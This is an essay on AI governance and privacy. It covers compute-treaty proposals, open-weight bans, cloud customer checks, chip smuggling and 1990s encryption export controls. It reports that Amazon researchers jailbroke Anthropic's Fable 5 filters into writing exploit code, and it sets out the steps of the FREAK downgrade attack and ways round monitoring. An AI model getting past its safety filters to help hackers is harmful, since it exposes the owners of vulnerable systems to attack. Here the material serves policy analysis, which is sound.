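Alexander largely concedes the problem. Alexander writes that once people can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, a deal between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Stopping the trend entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". The planners propose to make advanced AI safe before then, in the years the deal gives them.

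The claim that an effective rule must cover personal devices is wrong about today's frontier models, but could become right about equally capable models within five or ten years. In the meantime, a government could reasonably adopt rules on data centres, but it should not promise that they will always work.

### Policing research instead of computers

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit does not have to shrink and be enforced on people's home computers. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and add that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They agree with Togelius on this point.

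The research ban would cover work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. To enforce it, governments would interview those people, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that any monitored training run used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

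This would put far fewer people under observation than monitoring every computer. Most of those people would still be innocent, though, and the state would be asking about their ideas and who they share those ideas with. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and say they are not excited about it.

Limits on research into new training methods may also be hard to enforce, because these methods often begin as small experiments and the treaty requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. Someone with 16 chips could finish a run just under that limit every week without telling anybody. Officials would probably hear about a discovery only if the researcher published it, told a colleague or tried it on a larger machine. By then a published method would be on thousands of computers. If small experiments turned out to matter, there would again be pressure to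 inspect private computers.

### Running a model that is already out

Alexander's figures about phones and decentralised runs apply to training. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model that fits on a gaming card does not need 300 million phones to run it, and a rule on chip factories does not restrict what they do with it.

Plan A would address this by having the United States and China ban companies from training new open-weight models from 2030. Alexander accepts that this would reduce freedom but denies that it involves surveillance, because officials would enforce the ban on a few large developers and nobody would search home computers for older models. Alexander also suspects that the ban might make little difference. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if that rises to $10 billion, companies may stop giving them away anyway.

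In exchange, companies would have to publish their research, so that any firm with enough chips could build a comparable model. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident, and notes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish.

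The ban does not begin until 2030. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos within six to twelve months. The two models' hacking skills had alarmed the US government enough that it temporarily banned Fable, while Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. If that forecast holds, people will have had models at least that strong on their own disks for about three years when the ban begins, and they can keep running and fine-tuning them.

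Scher and colleagues see the same difficulty and conclude that governments must act earlier. They write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which "would require more invasive measures". Togelius and Howard's argument is strongest when dangerous weights are already public, because the owner's machine is then the only place left to enforce a rule against running them.

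Governments would struggle to agree on even modest inspection of devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judges that countries could verify some kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices with AI in sensitive fields such as weapons. Inspecting everyone's phone would be much harder to justify than inspecting soldiers' equipment.

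### Watching the data centre instead

Keeping inspectors out of homes does not guarantee privacy if most computing moves to data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes this its main privacy objection to Plan A. In the essay's account of the plan, governments could read AI traffic in data centres as plain text by tapping the optical cables. Plan A also predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI. A government that can read all AI use could then see how people run a business, design a product or plan an election campaign. Without new open-weight models, people would have less and less chance of doing these things anywhere else.

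The planners do include some privacy protection. They would reserve up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of conversations, and up to 100 million for services that keep records only some of the time. Up to 100 billion could run with no such protection. If all three limits were reached, about 0.1% of the total would be protected. That would still be a lot of compute, since 100 million H100-equivalents is about six times all the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. But the fully private share is tiny, and the essayist points out that only comparatively weak models could use it.

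The essayist also sees nothing that would make either government follow the privacy rules. Plan A has an elaborate deterrent against leaving the treaty, in which each country could shut down the other's chips, but it has no similar penalty for reading people's conversations.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown of AI development, because under them fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private computing. That is a large concession, since much of the objection is to the ban and the limits on private computing. It is less clear what would replace the ban. When a commenter predicted that terrorists would use open models to engineer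 pandemics, the plan's side replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

Other commenters asked what would change, since the US government can already demand conversations from companies that host AI. But American law requires it to go to a company and give a reason, and a tap on the cable would remove both steps. The essayist also compares open-weight models to strong encryption. Most people may never need either, but if enough ordinary people use them, using them is no longer grounds for suspicion, and anyone who comes under threat can switch to them.

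### Home servers and chips that refuse to train

The AI Futures Project has a plan for when consumer hardware becomes a threat. If production were approaching about twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments could cap production and let companies trade permits. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign phone and laptop chips so that they cannot train AI. Alexander says that nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence, and that the permits would work like a tax.

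Several readers of Astral Codex Ten were unconvinced. One had built a home computer in 2016 from cheap second-hand server parts, and feared having to register the next one, because today's data-centre chips will eventually be sold cheaply too. The reader also did not want a computer with a lock that somebody else controls. Others doubted that anyone could make a chip that does graphics but not AI, since both consist largely of the same multiplications.

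The most serious worry was that the rule might eventually cover ordinary computers. If regulators set a threshold, chip makers will design products that fall just under it, as Nvidia did when the United States restricted sales to China. Regulators will then lower the threshold, and a few rounds of this may be enough to reach ordinary computers.

Supporters answered that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. The US Food and Drug Administration acts against apple butter that averages four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams, and nobody thinks this leads to inspections of home kitchens. Supporters also argued that AI chips are specialised enough to tell apart from graphics cards. But consumer hardware, unlike apple butter, improves every year. Plan A would restrict it only once it had become good enough to matter, and by then the difference between the two kinds of chip might have shrunk.

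A chip that cannot train AI need not send any information to anyone. Its owner would lose a capability they had paid for, but would not be under surveillance. Monitoring would return if owners found ways to unlock the chips and a government decided to look for unlocked ones.

### Who would hold the power

Some critics of Plan A object to the state's role in it. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), presents the writer Ramez Naam as a good representative of this view. Naam objects that the plan violates the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against searches, in order to stop "a made up threat". Mowshowitz replies that governments already impose worse restrictions for worse reasons, and asks readers to compare the plan with the lockdowns that another pandemic would bring. Alexander makes a similar point about banks, which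 watch customers' payments, and about OpenAI, whose staff have debated whether to report a user to the police.

Banks are already monitored, which answers critics who think Plan A would be the first step into a surveillance state. But this is a poor argument for taking another step, because it gives someone who dislikes bank monitoring no reason to accept data-centre monitoring too.

In a better reply, Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse a system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers, and suggest limiting the risk through narrow powers, shared control between countries and openness. But they think not intervening would be more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with little oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Howard also fears concentrated power but expects licensing to cause it, because if only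 a few companies may hold the strongest models, ambitious people will try to run those companies, steal the models or take over the agency that issues the licences.

Both fears are plausible. Howard's safeguard would be to spread the models themselves, while the planners would spread the research and the chips. A commenter on the essay doubted that the planners' approach could last, arguing that the governments carrying out any plan to share power would always prefer a similar plan that let them keep it. Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that control by a group of governments, some of them democracies, is much less bad than control by one dictator.

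The deal might also fail after governments had built the monitoring systems. Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The chip registers and cable taps would still exist after the treaty ended, and governments could keep them for other purposes.

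Even if monitoring personal computers is intolerable, it does not follow that governments should drop the rules. Togelius writes that avoiding such monitoring is worth sacrificing "almost anything", but that no sacrifice is necessary because AI poses no credible existential threat. The argument depends heavily on that belief. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their treaty, so for them the prospect of monitoring home computers in ten years is a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz has the impression that people who equate chip controls with dictatorship rarely expect superintelligence soon. Mowshowitz does expect it soon, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

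## Licensing chips, cloud services and models

Governments that want to control AI without inspecting homes usually use licences. A company must get permission before it sells a chip, rents out computing power or releases a model, and it can lose that permission if it breaks the conditions. Licences fit naturally at chokepoints, where many users depend on a few firms.

Having few firms to supervise spares ordinary users from surveillance only if they lack an easy substitute and the firms can obey the rule without identifying each user. If there is an easy substitute, users will switch to it, and the government will have to extend enforcement there too.

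The removal of lead from American petrol shows why that matters. For years filling stations sold both leaded and unleaded petrol. Cars with catalytic converters needed unleaded, but many owners bought leaded because it was cheaper, and nobody could watch every pump. This stopped when refineries could no longer supply leaded petrol for any car. There were few refineries and drivers could not make their own fuel, so regulators could enforce the rule without checking what each customer drove.

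### Chips and their buyers

As with petrol, a few firms dominate the supply of AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point to this concentration in chip design, manufacture and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei and Cambricon make some alternative AI chips in China, but many buyers there still go to great lengths to get Nvidia's.

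American chip controls depend on who the buyer is. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) clarified that the rule applies wherever the company itself is. A seller in Singapore therefore has to find out who owns its customer.

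In January 2026 the government loosened the rule for China while asking for much more information. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they had previously refused nearly all of them. To qualify, an exporter has to satisfy conditions about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's own customers:

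- An independent American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.
- China and Macau together may receive at most half as much computing power in that type of chip as American customers have bought, and the exports must not delay any American order.
- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are meant to keep such users from renting the chips remotely.
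- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to list every intended remote user in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or with a parent company there. The buyer may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test checks chips before they reach customers and reveals nothing about any person. But the list of remote users can identify people, because a Chinese cloud company has to give its client list to an American exporter, who passes it to the American government. Most clients will be businesses, but the rule sets no minimum size, so a student who rents one chip for a weekend appears to belong on the list too. BIS estimates that the standard application form takes about half an hour, which seems too short to include compiling a cloud company's client list.

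Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres that Chinese firms use to train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule makes an exception for companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Each of these steps closed a gap and made sellers responsible for knowing more about people further down the supply chain.

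### How smugglers get round the licences

Smugglers have mostly lied about buyers and destinations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. In Florida, prosecutors allege that a company named Janford Realtor bought processors bound for China although it had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports there needed no licence at the time. In Houston, prosecutors say, a warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

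The largest scheme described there involved servers made by Super Micro Computer. In August 2025 the company's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others were allegedly recorded using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

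Taiwan has charged nine people over 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which prosecutors say reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the alleged central figure was a senior manager at Nvidia. At the usual eight chips per server, 74 servers hold about 600 chips. That is a tiny share of the world's AI computing, but far more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the treaty drafted by MIRI staff would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. Court cases give only a lower bound on smuggling, because they leave out any shipments that went undetected.

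According to EconoTimes, the defendants in the five American schemes allegedly lied about who was buying the chips and where they were going, rather than how fast they were, because American law had made the buyer and destination decisive. Investigators searched warehouses, shipping papers and company records. They did not need to look inside anyone's home, and the people they investigated were mostly traders handling millions of dollars of equipment. This makes chip smuggling a much better target for enforcement than private use of AI, even though enforcement still has large gaps. A chip that could prove its own location would defeat the dummy servers, which is one reason for the interest in attestation, discussed below.

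### What a cloud company can learn from its bills

Export licences for chips can miss companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies help close this gap. They compare cloud companies to airlines, which governments require to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. A cloud company would secure its data centres against theft of model weights, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut them off.

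The scheme is appealing because two of the most useful facts are available without reading a customer's data: how much computing the customer used and roughly what kind of job it was.

The amount follows from the bill. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s, each doing about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, for 30 days can use at most

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A customer who rents eight for a weekend can't get past about 1.4 × 10²¹, several thousand times less. The company knows both figures before it learns anything about what its customers are computing.

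Training a model and serving it to users put different loads on the hardware. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Serving a model usually involves many separate small jobs, and the load rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could probably learn to tell the two apart from technical data they already have. They also say that someone might be able to disguise a training run, and that making the method robust needs more research.

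To find out what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, a cloud company would currently have to look at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware lets customers prove particular facts while keeping the rest secret, will eventually make this unnecessary.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the part of the scheme that identifies people. An American executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those who trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues would have extended the checks to Americans whose computing reached the same level. This could well be less intrusive than checking only foreigners. To find its foreign customers, a company has to establish every customer's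 nationality, including that of a student renting one chip. If the test is the amount of computing, the company can check only the few customers who spend millions.

A customer could split a job among ten cloud companies, each of which would see only a tenth of it. Splitting makes training slower and harder, for the same reason that pooling home computers does. To detect this, somebody would have to combine the customer records of all ten companies, and some of the names would probably be false, since buyers of smuggled chips have used shell companies. Heim and colleagues also accept that the scheme needs many countries to join, because developers could move to those that stayed out. The scheme does not cover people who rent access to a finished model, so it offers little help in enforcing rules on use.

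### The order of 12 June 2026

Hosted models are the easiest part of AI to license because each has an operator who can turn it off. In June 2026 the US government relied on this to take two models offline worldwide.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which it considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most requests related to hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round the filters. They got Fable to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

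The two sides disagree about what happened next. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic maintained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that turned up minor, already known flaws.

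At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company, effective immediately, to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody within hours. Its other models kept working.

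Talks followed, and almost 80 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but kept the ban on Fable. On the same day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first release its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and both Anthropic models were available again the next day.

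Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what changed in between. The company trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. It also tested whether the jailbreak had exposed anything unusual, and found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, foreigners who lost Fable could have got the same help elsewhere, so the order failed the test of restricting something with no easy substitute.

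### Is using a model an export?

The order rested on export law, which nobody had applied to the use of an AI model before. It took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department uses such letters fairly often to stop sales of chip technology to named customers in China. No previous letter had covered all foreigners.

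Export rules cover more than goods crossing a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The dispute was about whether a model releases technology when it answers a question.

The argument against treating use of Fable as an export is fairly strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable never sees its weights, design or source code, only its answers. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The deemed export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)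 adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government had two possible replies. First, access might give away the technology bit by bit, because someone who asks a model a huge number of questions can use the answers to train another model. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. Second, the legal definition of technology includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers. But the letter listed the two models without identifying any dangerous answers. One of the regulations it cited concerns military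 intelligence in specific countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian law firm.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on the order. Any company that sells AI over the internet could face the same kind of order, and none knows whether it would be lawful.

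### Checking everybody to find the foreigners

The Fable order shows how a rule about identity can affect people it does not restrict. It defined a foreign person as anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore barred a French engineer on a work visa in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic could not have told the two apart by internet address or payment card. To keep Fable running for Americans, it would have had to ask every user, including Americans, for something like a passport.

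Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, so it had to either build a very large identity database or shut down worldwide. It shut down, partly because it had no time to build the database. Next time, a company might have one ready. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider internal controls that check users' nationality. A company that had collected identity documents from everyone would lose far less business under a similar order, so the threat of such an order gives companies a commercial reason to collect the documents.

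The partial approval of 26 June avoided this problem. Anthropic knew the approved organisations by name, and the government had dropped the question of their employees' citizenship. About 200 firms had used Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders earlier that month. An identity rule is manageable for 200 firms that want the company to know who they are, but extending it to the general public makes it very intrusive.

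The eventual remedy for Fable was a new filter that treats requests the same way regardless of who sends them or from where. It still involves surveillance, since software examines everyone's requests and Anthropic now keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. But users do not have to show a passport, and a false alarm does much less harm than it would in a police investigation, because the system passes the request to a weaker model.

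Others drew a lesson about process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the United States now had a licensing system for new models, though not one that anyone had asked for. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace secret letters with published standards and a defined procedure. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism. That kind of licence could be based entirely on tests of the model. Anthropic has started drafting a scale that could be part of it, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

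### Restricting open-weight models

The government could make Fable unavailable in an evening because Anthropic controlled every copy. Officials can't do that to a model once its weights are published, so the argument in 2026 has been about what to do before publication. Plan A would ban new open-weight models, while Tse and colleagues propose voluntary tests before release. Gladstein would presumably think a ban helps governments that watch dissidents.

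Developers are the obvious people to regulate, and there are few enough of them to supervise. But Chinese companies make most of the popular open-weight models, so an American release licence would stop an American company from publishing its weights without stopping Alibaba. To keep Alibaba's models out, the United States would have to block foreign websites or monitor what Americans download. Current export rules also generally exempt software that is already widely distributed, and any attempt to change this would raise free-speech claims like those made in the earlier fight over encryption.

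Hosting sites could do more. Hugging Face could remove a named model, which would affect a lot of people because so many downloads are of a few popular models. Finding the copies is harder. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but compressing the model or altering a single weight changes the fingerprint, and people have published a huge number of altered models. A government could go further and require the site to check the identity of everyone who downloads a powerful model. The site would then hold a register of people who own private AI, which the governments Gladstein worries about would very much want. The register would not show what any of those people did with the model.

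Cloud companies could refuse to offer particular models as a ready-made service. A customer could still rent bare chips and upload the weights. To stop that, the company would have to inspect the customer's files, which Heim and colleagues tried to avoid. Governments could also bar their own contractors, banks or power companies from using certain models. They already inspect many of these organisations, so the extra surveillance would be small, but the rule would cover only those organisations.

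None of these measures does much about copies that people already have. A model like gpt-oss-20b fits on a cheap memory stick and runs without an internet connection. A parliament could outlaw possessing the file, but the police could enforce that law only by searching people's drives. At best, a restriction would hold openly available models at roughly the level they had reached when it began. A ban is less useful when the best of them are already only months behind the closed models.

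Strict licensing of hosted models may also push people towards open ones. Legion lost a tool it relied on, without warning and through no fault of its own. A business in that position could reasonably decide to run its next model on its own server, where neither the provider nor the government can switch it off or see how it is used.

### Keeping the licences away from small users

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards to address the privacy risks of controlling computing power. They say governments should exempt small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI, and should develop and use techniques that protect privacy. They also say governments should control computing only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm is done, periodically review which technologies they control, and give the people affected substantive and procedural protection.

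The Fable order did badly on the last of these. The letter was secret, took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. The January chip rule did better on process because it is public and has specific conditions, but it did not exempt small customers of Chinese cloud companies. Both failures were avoidable. For example, BIS could set a minimum size for customers on the list of remote users without weakening the rule much, because one rented chip is of little use for training a frontier model.

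The exemption for small users looks harder to sustain. Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms and hardware among the main threats to their approach, along with specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little computing. As with the MIRI treaty's limit on chips, a threshold meant to catch models of a given ability would have to fall to about a third of its previous level every year, on the estimate that the treaty's drafters cite. If an hour on an H100 costs $2.50, 10²⁵ FLOP at the chip's full speed would cost about $7 million. A cloud company that checked only customers above that level would check very few people. But the threshold would fall to jobs costing about $260,000 after three years and about $29,000 after five, which a university department or a small start-up could afford. Falling rental prices would lower these costs further.

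Whether the threshold has to fall depends on the rule's purpose. If a government wants to know who is building the world's most capable models, it can raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and the rule will still cover a few big companies. If it wants to prevent anyone from building a model that could help start an epidemic, it has to lower the threshold as cheaper equipment becomes able to produce such a model. The rule will then reach the small users the threshold was meant to protect, and the government will have to give up either that protection or the rule's purpose, unless better defences have made such models less dangerous.

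## What encryption export controls achieved

In the 1990s the United States used export licences to limit the spread of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Critics of AI controls often cite the episode because encryption software, like a local AI model, is a file that people can copy for free and run on their own computers. The government kept strong encryption out of most ordinary products for several years but failed to keep it from people determined to have it, and then dropped most of the controls.

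### Munitions, spare keys and retreat

During the Cold War the US government put encryption on its munitions list, alongside weapons. Exporters needed a State Department licence, and the department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Americans could use any encryption they liked inside the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys.

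An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case three years later without giving a reason.

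Also in 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow, in which the state holds a spare key. Manufacturers would put a government-designed chip called Clipper into telephones to encrypt calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each keep half of a spare key to every chip and release the halves to police who had a court order. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while disabling the spare key.

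The administration then loosened export rules for companies that promised to develop products with "key recovery", in which private firms would hold spare keys. From late 1996, those companies could export 56-bit products for two years. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on key recovery, though some kept lobbying against the policy. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to back key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products without the promise. Rules issued in January 2000 let them export retail products with keys of any length, after a technical review, to all but seven countries that Washington accused of sponsoring terrorism.

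Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control* to find out why key escrow failed. Most mainly credited the software industry, which argued that foreigners would not buy products the US government could unlock. The group was small and recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and a former NSA technical director credited the courts instead. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer in the early 1990s, thought nobody had looked very closely at whether the industry's argument was true.

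The Commerce Department still controls encryption exports, but mostly through paperwork. A company can usually sell a product with keys of any length after classifying it under the rules or sending it for review. Anyone may post source code for standard encryption online. Licences still matter for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and for some specialised equipment going to foreign governments. Officials also remain interested in cryptography research. In December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography.

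### How long the weak keys lasted

The exportable keys did not protect anyone for long.

| Key length | Who broke one | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | A French student with about 120 workstations and two larger machines, 1995 | 8 days |
| 40 bits | A Berkeley student with about 250 workstations, 1997 | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | Volunteers pooling thousands of computers over the internet, 1997 | About 4.5 months from the start of the contest |
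| 56 bits | A purpose-built machine, 1998 | 56 hours |
| 56 bits | The same machine with volunteers' computers, 1999 | 22 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built the 1998 machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it about 10²⁰ years. Later that year, the government allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption, which the machine could already break in a few days.

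Companies shipped weaker products for years because of the limit. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everybody else. Many other companies did not want to maintain two versions, and Jarvis and Martin report that they often made only the weaker one. The export rules therefore left Americans less secure too, although Congress had never restricted what encryption they could use.

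Foreign companies sold encryption that American companies could not export. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, the 56-bit American standard. The association was lobbying against the controls, and its count did not measure the products' quality or sales. But in 1998 a committee advising the president also found that American software firms were teaming up with foreign encryption suppliers, and that the policy had helped companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

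The controls delayed strong encryption in the products most people used, which was probably what the NSA cared about most. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would happily have accepted a world in which no company earning more than $10 million a year wrote encryption software, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP was available to everyone, but hardly anyone could work out how to use it. For most of the decade, ordinary email and web traffic stayed easy to read.

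It is much harder to find anything the controls prevented for good. A criminal or a foreign army that wanted strong encryption could get PGP or buy a foreign product. The delay may still have been valuable to the NSA, but outsiders can't tell, because the intelligence it gathered is secret. The FBI warned in 1992 that within three years it might understand no more than 40% of its wiretaps. That did not happen, possibly in part because of the controls. But strong encryption became common after 2000, and the police still ended up with far more data than before.

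### The weak modes that companies never removed

The controls also caused harm long after the government had relaxed them. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first select an encryption method. In the 1990s, developers gave servers "export-grade" methods so that the servers could work with foreign browsers, and many developers never removed those methods.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which allowed an attacker to exploit these leftovers:

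1. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a café's wireless network, and changes the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption.
2. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest of its type that the old rules allowed. (Keys of this type have to be much longer, because breaking one means factoring a large number instead of trying every key.)
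3. A bug makes the browser accept the weak key, though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker factors the key, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read or change what passes between the two sides.

Many servers reused the same weak key until they restarted, so an attacker could do the slow work of breaking it in advance. More than a third of the web servers that browsers trusted still accepted requests for export-grade encryption.

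Two months later another team published Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same few 512-bit numbers. After a week of computing for one of those numbers, the researchers could break individual connections that used it in about a minute each. Around 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

The victims in 2015 had no connection to the people the NSA had wanted to listen to in 1993. When a government asks manufacturers to weaken something that everybody uses, the weakness can outlast the reason for it.

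### Code as speech

Several Americans challenged the export licences under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government restricted encryption but not hash functions, which produce a short fingerprint of a file. He wrote a small program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into encryption, could not get permission to publish it, and sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that the licensing standard, which let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national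 security or foreign policy, was "little better than no constraint at all".

The court then measured the scheme against three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

- The restraint may last only for a specified, limited time.
- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

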